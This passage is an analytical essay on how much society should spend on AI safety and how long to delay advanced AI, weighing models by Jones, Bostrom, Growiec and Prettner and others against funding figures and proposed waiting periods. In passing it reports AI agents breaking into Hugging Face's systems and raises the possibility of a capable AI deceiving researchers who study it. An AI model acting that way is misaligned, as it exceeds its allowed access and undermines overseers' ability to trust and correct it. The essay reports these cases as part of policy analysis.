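How much to spend on AI safety depends on how much each extra dollar lowers the risk. The economist Jones, who values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption, built a model to find the best amount. He had asked in an earlier paper whether anyone should develop advanced AI. In this model he assumes that somebody will, so the only decision left is how much to spend on making it safer.

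### The condition for the best amount

In Jones's model, a person divides her income *y* between consumption and safety spending, *x*. About ten years later she faces a single risk of extinction, δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. Everyone else makes the same choice, so in effect she decides for the whole country. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth *V*. She chooses *x* to maximise

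*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × *V*.

The first term is what she gets from consumption now. The second is the life that follows, weighted by her chance of living to see it. She should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar would do her just as much good if she spent it on herself. Jones rearranges this condition into

safety spending ÷ consumption = η × δ × *v*.

Here δ is the risk and *v* is the value of her remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

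Suppose everyone considers spending 1% more on safety. The extra cost is 1% of what they already spend. In return, the risk δ falls by η% of itself, and *v* converts that fall into years of consumption. If the gain is bigger than the cost, they are spending too little. The two are equal when total safety spending, in years of consumption, is η × δ × *v*.

Jones tries this with an effectiveness of 0.01, so that spending 1% more would lower a 1% risk only to 0.9999%. Even doubling the budget would remove less than a hundredth of the danger. He still gets

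0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Safety spending should then be 1.8% of consumption, although it achieves very little, because what it protects is worth so much.

### From the example to a budget

Effectiveness changes as spending rises, so Jones needs a curve that links the two. In his baseline the risk starts at 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part. If people spend *G* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk, in percent, is

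0.5 + 0.5 × (½)^*G*.

With these numbers, the optimal spending in Jones's model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the optimal share is 8.3%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the optimal share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

Jones was guessing at most of these inputs, so he ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP a year on average, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. For example, either lowering the assumed risk to 0.1% or making the spending five times less effective would reduce the best amount from its baseline to zero.

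Jones also points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. He uses the example to show that a country has paid on this scale before, and doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

### Whether the budget breaks even

If a life is valued at 180 years of consumption, giving up 1% of consumption for ten years is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 1 in 1,800, or 0.06 percentage points. That is a ninetieth of the 5% risk that the median AI researcher gave, an eighteenth of a 1% risk, and about a seventh of the superforecasters' 0.38%. Someone who agreed with LeCun that the risk is below 0.01% could not justify the payment, because the whole risk is smaller than the reduction required.

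Jones's baseline budget fails this test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, which the model treats as equal to 1.58 years of consumption, and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, that reduction is worth only 0.6 years. Jones uses about 120 years in this calculation, because people will have less life left when the catastrophe comes and he discounts the future. At 120, the reduction is worth 0.4 years, about a quarter of what Americans would pay for it.

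| Case | Share of GDP recommended each year | Total cost, in years of GDP | Fall in risk, in percentage points | Value of that fall, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% | 1.58 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 2.32 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The March 2025 version of the paper seems to contain a mismatch of units. Its model includes the protection that ten years of payments would buy, but subtracts only one year's payment from people's well-being. Subtracting all ten years' payments has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. With that correction, the best amount to spend is 15.8% for a 10% risk, 8.3% for a 5% risk, and zero for a 1% risk or any other risk below about 2.4%. The best amount is also zero in more than four in five of the simulations.

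The 1.8% example holds if it means a single payment of 1.8% of one year's consumption, or 0.18% a year for a decade. The simple arithmetic in Jones's introduction is also right. Removing a 1% risk entirely is worth $100,000 a person, which would justify paying 5–10% of income for ten or twenty years. But under the baseline assumptions, no amount of spending could remove the entire risk.

With the researchers' 5% risk estimate, the corrected model can still produce a very large budget. Its result of zero spending at 1% risk depends heavily on Jones's guess that removing half of the removable risk takes a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion. If safety research is cheaper than that, some spending is worthwhile at much lower risks.

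### A price for perfect safety

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches larger numbers by a different method. It considers a benevolent planner in a world where AI already runs the economy. There is a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone immediately and, if it doesn't, a 1% chance that it does so 50 years later. To remove both risks, the planner would be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year for ever. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3% (the rate at which the planner marks down future well-being), the share is about 25%.

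Growiec and Prettner misleadingly describe this as the price even for someone with LeCun's very low estimate. To match his figure of less than 0.01%, they made up a set of probabilities that includes a 50% chance that such AI ever arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over. The planner pays in a world where both have already happened, so the risk she removes is about 2%, some 200 times LeCun's figure.

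The rest of the difference from Jones comes from what the planner is protecting and what she gets for her money. For the immediate risk alone, their model implies that she would give up a share equal to

1 − *e*^(−*p* × (10.8 + *g*/ρ)),

where *p* is the risk, *g* the growth rate and ρ the discount rate. If growth and the discount rate are both 5%, a 1% risk gives 11%. The logarithmic model built on Jones's value of life, 1 − *e*^(−4.5*p*), gives only 4.4%.

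The 10.8 means that a year of life is worth 10.8 times what a person spends in that year. Jones's figure is 4.5. Growiec and Prettner measure well-being from the level of consumption at which life is no better than death, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that much, which in effect sets the level at about a dollar a year. Raising it to around $500 would lower the 10.8 to Jones's 4.5. Nobody has good evidence about where the level belongs, since hardly anyone lives on so little, but choosing a dollar instead of $500 more than doubles the estimated value of a year of life.

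The other term, *g*/ρ, accounts for the AI boom that survivors would enjoy. It adds 1 when growth and the discount rate are equal, but 10 when the economy grows at 30% and the planner discounts at 3%. Jones's baseline leaves out this boom.

Their planner also gets complete safety for her money. The 10% is therefore the most she would pay for a guarantee, just as $1,660 is the most the homeowner would pay for full cover. It isn't an estimate of how much to spend on research that might not work. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is underinvesting colossally in AI safety. They may be right, but to show it they would need to know what the investment achieves.

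### What people spend now

The best public count of philanthropic money is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 list of the main funders. Its entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 figure comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Many entries are best guesses, and some grants appear twice because one funder gave money to another.

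Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That is around 170 times the donations expected for 2026. The gap used to be wider. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) compared Jones's results with an estimate of just over $100 million for 2024 and concluded that the United States alone should spend at least 3,000 times as much. The 2024 and 2026 figures may not cover the same things, but donors have clearly increased their spending a great deal.

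AI companies also pay for safety work, but they publish much less about it. Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company warned that this percentage doesn't measure the whole effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

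Company spending figures still allow a rough upper limit on the computing bill. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of it had gone to research and none to serving customers, 6% would be $600 million a quarter, or $2.4 billion a year. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and 6% of that would be $3 billion. Adding the donations gives about $7 billion, or 0.02% of US GDP. This total leaves out salaries, governments and other companies, but the amounts it includes are high estimates.

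Donations may soon grow much faster. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expected new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so. Most of the $40 billion would go to causes other than AI safety, and even all of it would be only an eighth of 1% of GDP. The donations would also depend on AI companies staying valuable. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the companies' value fell by 80%, since many of the largest donors hold their wealth in AI. One reply was that the money might matter less then, because a crash would probably mean AI was advancing more slowly.

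### What the money buys

Nobody can specify in a research grant how much protection the money will buy, as an insurer can in a fire policy, so economists have to assume a number. Jones's baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. His simulations draw both fractions at random, with every value between almost zero and almost one equally likely. He presents these as assumptions, and it is hard to see an alternative.

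Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI lab that divides its computing power among safety research, research on more capable systems, and customers. In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Jones's baseline budget also removes about a third of the risk, but it costs nearly $50 trillion, whereas in Gan's model a similar cut leaves the lab's customers with less service. Both estimates of risk reduction are guesses, because neither is based on measurements of what past safety research achieved.

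People don't agree on what the money would pay for. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised this problem in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* During the pandemic, people could see what they were giving up and what it protected them from. With AI, many of the measures that researchers propose would also hold back development, so it is hard to separate a safety budget from a decision to slow down. Lashkari also notes that total US investment in AI was about 1% of GDP, so Jones's minimum would have meant spending about as much on safety as on AI itself. It isn't obvious that there were enough trained people or promising projects to use that much money.

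Lashkari suggests allowing for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown. One way to model it is to judge each option by the worst probabilities that seem plausible. This supports a bigger safety budget if the only unknown is how dangerous AI will be. But if people are equally unsure whether safety research works, the worst plausible case is that the danger is high and the research does nothing, and someone who planned for that case would spend the money on something else.

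The case for spending the next billion dollars on AI safety is stronger than the case for spending the next trillion. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million. If the $1.8 billion from donors lowered that risk from 1% to 0.999%, the reduction would be worth $34 billion to Americans alone, about 19 times its cost.

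Jones's curve makes the early money look worse than this because it treats the thousandth billion as almost exactly as useful as the first, whereas donors usually try to fund the most promising work first. On his baseline numbers, $1 billion would lower the risk by only about 1 in 9 million. A sceptic could well believe that, or that the true figure is zero. For instance, Coefficient Giving has given $36 million to Redwood Research, which helped to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Stan. The investigation produced knowledge that somebody might use to prevent worse incidents, but estimating how much that knowledge changes the probability of extinction takes a chain of judgements that nobody can check.

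Passing the government's test also doesn't make AI safety the best use of a donor's money. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post noted that the most effective global health charities save a life for about $5,000, 2,000 times less than $10 million. If $5,000 is the standard and all eight billion people count, $1 billion spent on AI safety has to lower the risk by 1 in 40,000. That is much harder than 1 in 3.4 million, though someone who takes the 5% seriously might still think it realistic. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was trying to persuade governments, which use the $10 million figure for everything else.

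### Whether $10 million is the right value

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but doubts that we can use the value of a statistical life to decide how much. That value comes from decisions about risks such as car and aircraft accidents, where some people die and everyone else carries on. Jones has to assume that extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier notes that society may not act as though this is true, and that some philosophers don't think extinction would be bad at all.

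In Jones's model, each person pays to lower her own risk of dying. If she would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in a car, it is hard to see why she should pay less to avoid the same chance of dying along with everyone else. She might pay more, since her children would die too. The sum of what people would pay for their own survival leaves out anything else that extinction would destroy, so by most people's values it probably understates what preventing extinction is worth.

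Chevalier also objects that the usual precautions mainly protect whoever takes them. A driver's seatbelt protects the driver. People who stayed home during the pandemic lowered their own risk most, and a government that invested in vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. If American research prevents an AI from killing everyone, it protects Brazilians as much as Americans.

Safety research would also protect people in other countries, but its value to Americans stays the same. Jones counts only American lives, and saving a Brazilian takes nothing away from them. The shared benefit does make the money harder to raise. An American who paid 1% of her income into a safety fund by herself would get almost nothing for it, because her contribution would be one part in hundreds of millions. She should want everyone to pay through taxes, even though she wouldn't pay alone. Jones suggests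 a tax on the chips used to train AI. Countries have no common tax authority, so each may wait for another to pay.

Chevalier looks at asteroids to see how much governments will pay to guard against a danger of this type. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby asteroids 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided very little money. Serious work on deflecting them began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path.

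An impact that could bring down civilisation happens about once in 700,000 years. One that could destroy a city happens about once in 20,000 years, and the United States covers 2% of the Earth's surface. Chevalier combines these figures to get a yearly risk to the country of 2.4 in a million. She guesses that NASA's programme has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 12 in a million, which would save about 4,100 lives on average in a population of 340 million. She puts the cost, generously, at $3 billion. The government has paid about $0.75 million per life saved, compared with the $7.5 million per life that Jones uses for people who will have 30 years left to live when the catastrophe comes.

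By Jones's standard, the United States spends about a tenth as much on asteroids as it would be willing to spend. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier cautions, among other things, that the government may have been willing to pay more per life than her figure suggests. This would be true if the first few billion dollars bought more protection than later billions would, or if the 2022 test went better than NASA could reasonably have expected.

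A bigger weakness is that the calculation treats a strike on one American city as if it killed the whole US population. City-destroying asteroids make up about 40% of the risk she counts. Without them the figure rises to about $1.2 million per life, which is still low. But the asteroid that NASA moved was only big enough to destroy a city. If the programme has reduced only that danger, and a strike would kill a million people, then $3 billion has saved about five American lives, at $600 million each. Whether the government is spending much too little or much too much therefore depends on which asteroids its money helps to stop, and that is a guess even though NASA has tested the technology in space.

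A government's spending is weak evidence of what it should spend. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA shouldn't take on asteroid defence, and 60% thought asteroid defence should be the agency's highest priority. She suggests that people may care less about extinction than Jones assumes, or that they care a great deal but find tiny probabilities hard to judge. In the second case, the low spending is a mistake that cost-benefit analysis could help to correct. Chevalier expects the probability to be even harder to judge for AI, where experts disagree about it.

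Her figure is more useful for testing how much the results depend on the $10 million. At $0.75 million per life, spending 1% of GDP for ten years would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1.2 percentage points to break even. That is more than the entire 1% risk in Jones's baseline, so anyone who shares his estimate would have to reject the large budgets. An extra $1 billion would have to lower the risk by only about 1 in 250,000.

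## The cost of safety when it is paid in delay

A seatbelt doesn't slow the car, and a homeowner who buys insurance can go on living in the house. Slowing AI down, however, postpones whatever good it would do, which might include cures for people who will otherwise die waiting. Delay could therefore lead to some deaths while preventing others, so the reduction in risk needed to justify it depends on how much good we expect from AI as well as on how dangerous we think it is.

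### Giving up a point of growth

In his remark about buying insurance, Amodei compared 9% growth with 10%. After ten years, an economy growing 10% a year is 2.59 times its starting size, while one growing 9% a year is 2.37 times its starting size. The slower economy is then 8.7% smaller and needs about 13 more months to reach the size the faster one had at ten years.

The shortfall builds up gradually, so over the decade people give up about half a year's income. If a life is valued at 180 years of consumption, that loss is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.27 percentage points, or 1 in 370. But if output then stays 8.7% lower for the other 30 years that Jones's average American has left, the total loss is about three years of income, and the risk has to fall by 1.7 points. That is a third of the 5% risk estimated by the median AI researcher, and more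 than the entire 1% risk in Jones's baseline. Amodei's trade is as modest as he made it sound only if output later catches up to where it would have been.

The 8.7% shortfall in output hardly depends on how fast AI makes the economy grow. If AI raised growth only to 3%, giving up a percentage point of growth would leave output 9.3% lower after ten years. The length of the delay depends more on the growth rate, because an economy growing at 2% would need nearly five years to make up that shortfall. Amodei may have meant that safety would reduce growth by a tenth, not by a whole percentage point. At 3% growth, a tenth is 0.3 points, and output would be only 2.9% lower after a decade.

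### A year of deaths

The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that 170,000 people die each day. If AI would end these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 62 million more of them. That is 0.75% of a world population of 8.3 billion, so a year's delay would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75% risk of extinction.

This assumes that AI ends death, which is about the most anyone could hope for. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths and break even at 0.075%. Slow adoption alone doesn't lower the figure. If cures take ten years to reach everyone, starting a year later delays every stage of the rollout by a year, and the same number of people miss out. The figure does fall if ordinary medical research would have found some of the cures anyway.

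Counting lives also leaves out how many years each person loses. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. If cures gave the people who now die another 10 years each, a year's delay would lose as many years of life as an extinction risk of about 0.19%. If cures gave them centuries, extinction would deprive everyone else of centuries too, and the figure would return to 0.75%.

### Growth against extinction

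Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which he wrote before his paper on safety spending. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years, *T*, to use it. They then switch it off for good and keep the income they have reached. They maximise

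*e*^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c* × *e*^(*gT*)),

where δ is the yearly risk, *g* the growth rate and *c* consumption today. The first part is the chance of surviving *T* years of AI, and the second is how good life is at the income those years produce.

Suppose each year of AI raises consumption by 10% (*g*) and carries a 1% chance (δ) of killing everyone. People should accept another year of AI as long as a year of life is worth less than *g* ÷ δ, or 10, times what they spend in it. Jones started the value of a year of life at 6 times annual consumption. With logarithmic utility, that multiple rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7, so it reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer. The chance that AI has killed everyone by then is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33%.

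More risk-averse people stop much sooner. Jones measures risk aversion by a number that equals 1 for logarithmic utility. At 2, people stop after about four and a half years and accept a 4% risk. At 3, they stop after about two and a half years and accept a 2% risk. When risk aversion is 2, extra money loses its value so fast that even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, which justifies at most a 14% risk. People stop well before that limit because most of the improvement comes from the first few doublings of income, after which they would be risking their lives for little further gain.

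The 33% also depends on the other inputs. At a yearly risk of 2%, *g* ÷ δ is 5, which is below 6, so people would never switch the AI on, however they felt about risk. If a year of life is worth only 4.5 times what they spend in it, as in Jones's later paper, they would run an AI with a 1% yearly risk for 55 years and accept a 42% total risk.

In Jones's model, people accept far more risk if AI also lowers death rates. A second car is worth less than the first, but a second forty years of life may be worth about as much as the first forty. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years, and people cared equally about all of them, they would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death even if extra money meant nothing to them. The risk a planner would accept therefore depends more on whether AI extends people's lives than on how rich it makes them.

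### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom builds his 2026 paper on that possibility. He rejects the common comparison of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to playing Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play is safe, but everyone alive today will die if nothing changes. Bostrom therefore replies to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He thinks a better comparison is "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, and the chances add up. The operation might kill her at once, or it might give her many more years in better health.

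He adopts a person-affecting view, on which we judge an outcome by its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and not by the possible people it prevents. His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

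(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below 97%.

The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give 33%, and five years would give 11%. The result also depends on how much people value later years of life compared with sooner ones. At an annual discount rate of 3%, a year of life counts for half as much if it comes 23 years later, and this discounting alone reduces the acceptable risk in Bostrom's formulas from 97% to 44%.

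### How long to wait for a better surgeon

A patient can put off an operation until surgeons get better at it, and Bostrom's next model adds this option. Each year of waiting lets safety researchers reduce the risk, but some people die who would have lived to benefit. In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk shrinks by 10% a year, the answer is about 19%. At a risk of 20%, another year's research would remove 2 percentage points. But in the model 2.5% of people die each year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting costs 2 percentage points as well.

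The table gives some of the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
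| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper has 14.3 years where the table has 31, but that seems to be a slip, since its own formula gives 31.)

Both very fast and very slow safety progress can favour an early launch. If researchers can remove 90% of the risk in a year, nobody needs to wait long, but if they can remove hardly any, waiting achieves little. A long wait makes sense between these extremes, when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

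Bostrom's death rate makes short delays look deadlier than they are. He spreads deaths evenly over 40 remaining years, so 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year. Only 62 million actually do, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will probably not die for decades. At the actual rate of 0.75%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, not 19%. Today's population will die faster as it ages, so the threshold should rise somewhat during a long wait. Even so, someone who starts with a 20% risk and expects it to shrink by 10% a year should wait closer to a decade than eight months.

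### Swift to harbour

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He reasons that researchers can then study the system itself instead of guessing from its predecessors. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI arrives and 25% a year for the year after that. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year from then on.

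Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk shrinks by 10% a year until then. Bostrom's best pause after AGI arrives is under four months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and three years if it is 80%. If people could also speed up AGI's arrival, then with a 20% risk today his best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it.

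This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed. Bostrom chose the 70% and the 25% to illustrate the idea. Progress could instead slow, because a system capable enough to be worth studying might also be able to deceive the people studying it. A developer who hurried to AGI and found that the research went no faster than before would have given up years of preparation for nothing.

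Bostrom thinks a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended, without giving the world a chance to get used to the systems in between. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

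The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or has terminal cancer has much less to lose from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom adds that if we give extra weight to people who are badly off, as many ethical theories do, the best date for society is earlier. The seatbelt comparison leaves out this conflict, because a driver who buckles up doesn't shorten anyone else's life.

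### People who don't exist yet

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He was counting everyone who might ever live. If civilisation could last for billions of years, a 10-million-year delay loses less than 1% of that time, which is a smaller loss than a 1% chance of losing all of it. If we count only the deaths of people alive today, and assume AI would prevent those deaths, the same reduction in risk is worth a delay of about 16 months.

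Bostrom could move from one answer to the other without changing his mind about any fact. He had already noted in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people should care more about speed. This makes delay different from money. Jones could give future generations no weight and still argue for spending a lot on safety, but on the same assumption a long delay is hard to justify unless the risk is high or AI would do little for people's health.

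Delay can be harmful even for someone who counts future people, because something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching AI against the risk from everything else. Waiting makes sense while each year of work lowers the AI risk by more than that year adds from other dangers. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and AI risk shrinks by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when AI risk reaches about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be reasonable for humanity, and noted that selfish people should accept even more.

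In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice to leave out future people. He thinks this lets Bostrom deny responsibility by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. He also objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live and mostly ignores what they want. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Finally, a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Häggström thinks nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

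The strongest objection to the surgery comparison is about consent. A heart patient who is afraid of the operation can refuse it without stopping her neighbour from having his. With superintelligence, the same choice has to apply to everyone. But a pause would also impose a decision on dying people who might have wanted to take the chance.

Many readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, made similar complaints, and Bostrom answered some of them. One said that existing people care about their children and about humanity's survival, so even a view limited to existing people shouldn't treat extinction as merely eight billion deaths. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more complicated correct view, so its implications were worth working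 out. He also thought that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. That seems true, but an elected politician would still probably regard human extinction as far worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of extinction to be read as the fraction of people who die. On that reading, the go/no-go calculation would favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. A 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk was acceptable. He had left out fairness and the possibility that later years of life are worth less, so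 he went on to more complicated models. He added that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the numbers were the same.

A third commenter tested how the results change if people care a little about the future, supposing they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 10% a year, they would accept a wait of nearly 20 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. So even a modest concern for the future removes much of the case for hurrying.

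Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. In the paper he considers a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years, and finds that waiting 50 years would then cause no more deaths than waiting less than 10 years does now. AI that is good at biology but much less capable in general might help achieve this, and people who favour delay could support building it.

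### Waiting to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give a reason to go slowly that doesn't depend on disaster being likely. In their model, industries can adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful, and society learns about the danger over time. If the technology does prove harmful, some of the industries using it can't go back. They find that the best policy is usually to adopt gradually at first and speed up as people become more confident that the technology is safe.

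Suppose a bank is considering an AI system that has an 80% chance of being safe and saving it $10 million, and a 20% chance of causing $30 million of damage that the bank can't undo. Buying it now is worth $2 million on average. Waiting a year would cost the bank $1 million of the savings. But if the bank learned during that year whether the system was safe, it could buy the system only if it was, and waiting would be worth 0.8 × $9 million, or $7.2 million, on average. In that case the bank should wait, even though buying now would be better than never buying.

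Waiting helps the bank only if it learns something. If it has a 10% chance of learning the answer during the year, waiting is worth $1.8 million and the bank should buy now. Waiting is worth as much as buying now when that chance is about 13%.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find, surprisingly, that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage it does is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. Usually the fastest-improving technologies spread fastest, because companies hurry to adopt them and don't pay for all the harm this does to others.

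Extinction is completely irreversible, so the argument for waiting should apply fully. But nobody could learn from extinction, so people would have to learn from tests or from smaller accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. When Bostrom added safety tests to his model, they didn't always lengthen the wait. In one scenario, the average wait rose from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the risk at launch fell from 20% to 17%. In another, good test results allowed people to launch two years sooner on average, with slightly more risk. He points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

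### What AI companies have offered

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for pacing AI, having previously argued only for measures that would barely slow it. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also said a more capable version of the agents in the Hugging Face incident could have done catastrophic damage. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He now believed that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent it on alignment.

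In November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he proposed a law to slow the process by which AI improves itself. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop later ones. Anthropic was trying its own 14-day wait. It had also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

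Requiring a wait before each new model is used would delay dangerous AI by less than the sum of the waits. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During each wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Waits of 60 to 90 days over six generations of models would add up to a delay of 12 to 18 months only if research stopped during each wait.

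Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave similar estimates on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, and the 14 days would delay it by about four weeks. Because the company's other research continued, the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent support.

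Lifland and his colleagues want a much longer delay. They believe that making the risk very small would take many years, and they don't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI's help. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

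### What each delay would have to achieve

If AI would end all deaths, each year of delay has to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many existing people as would die during that year.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Break-even fall in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 0.005 |
| 14-day wait | 4–5 weeks | 0.06–0.08 |
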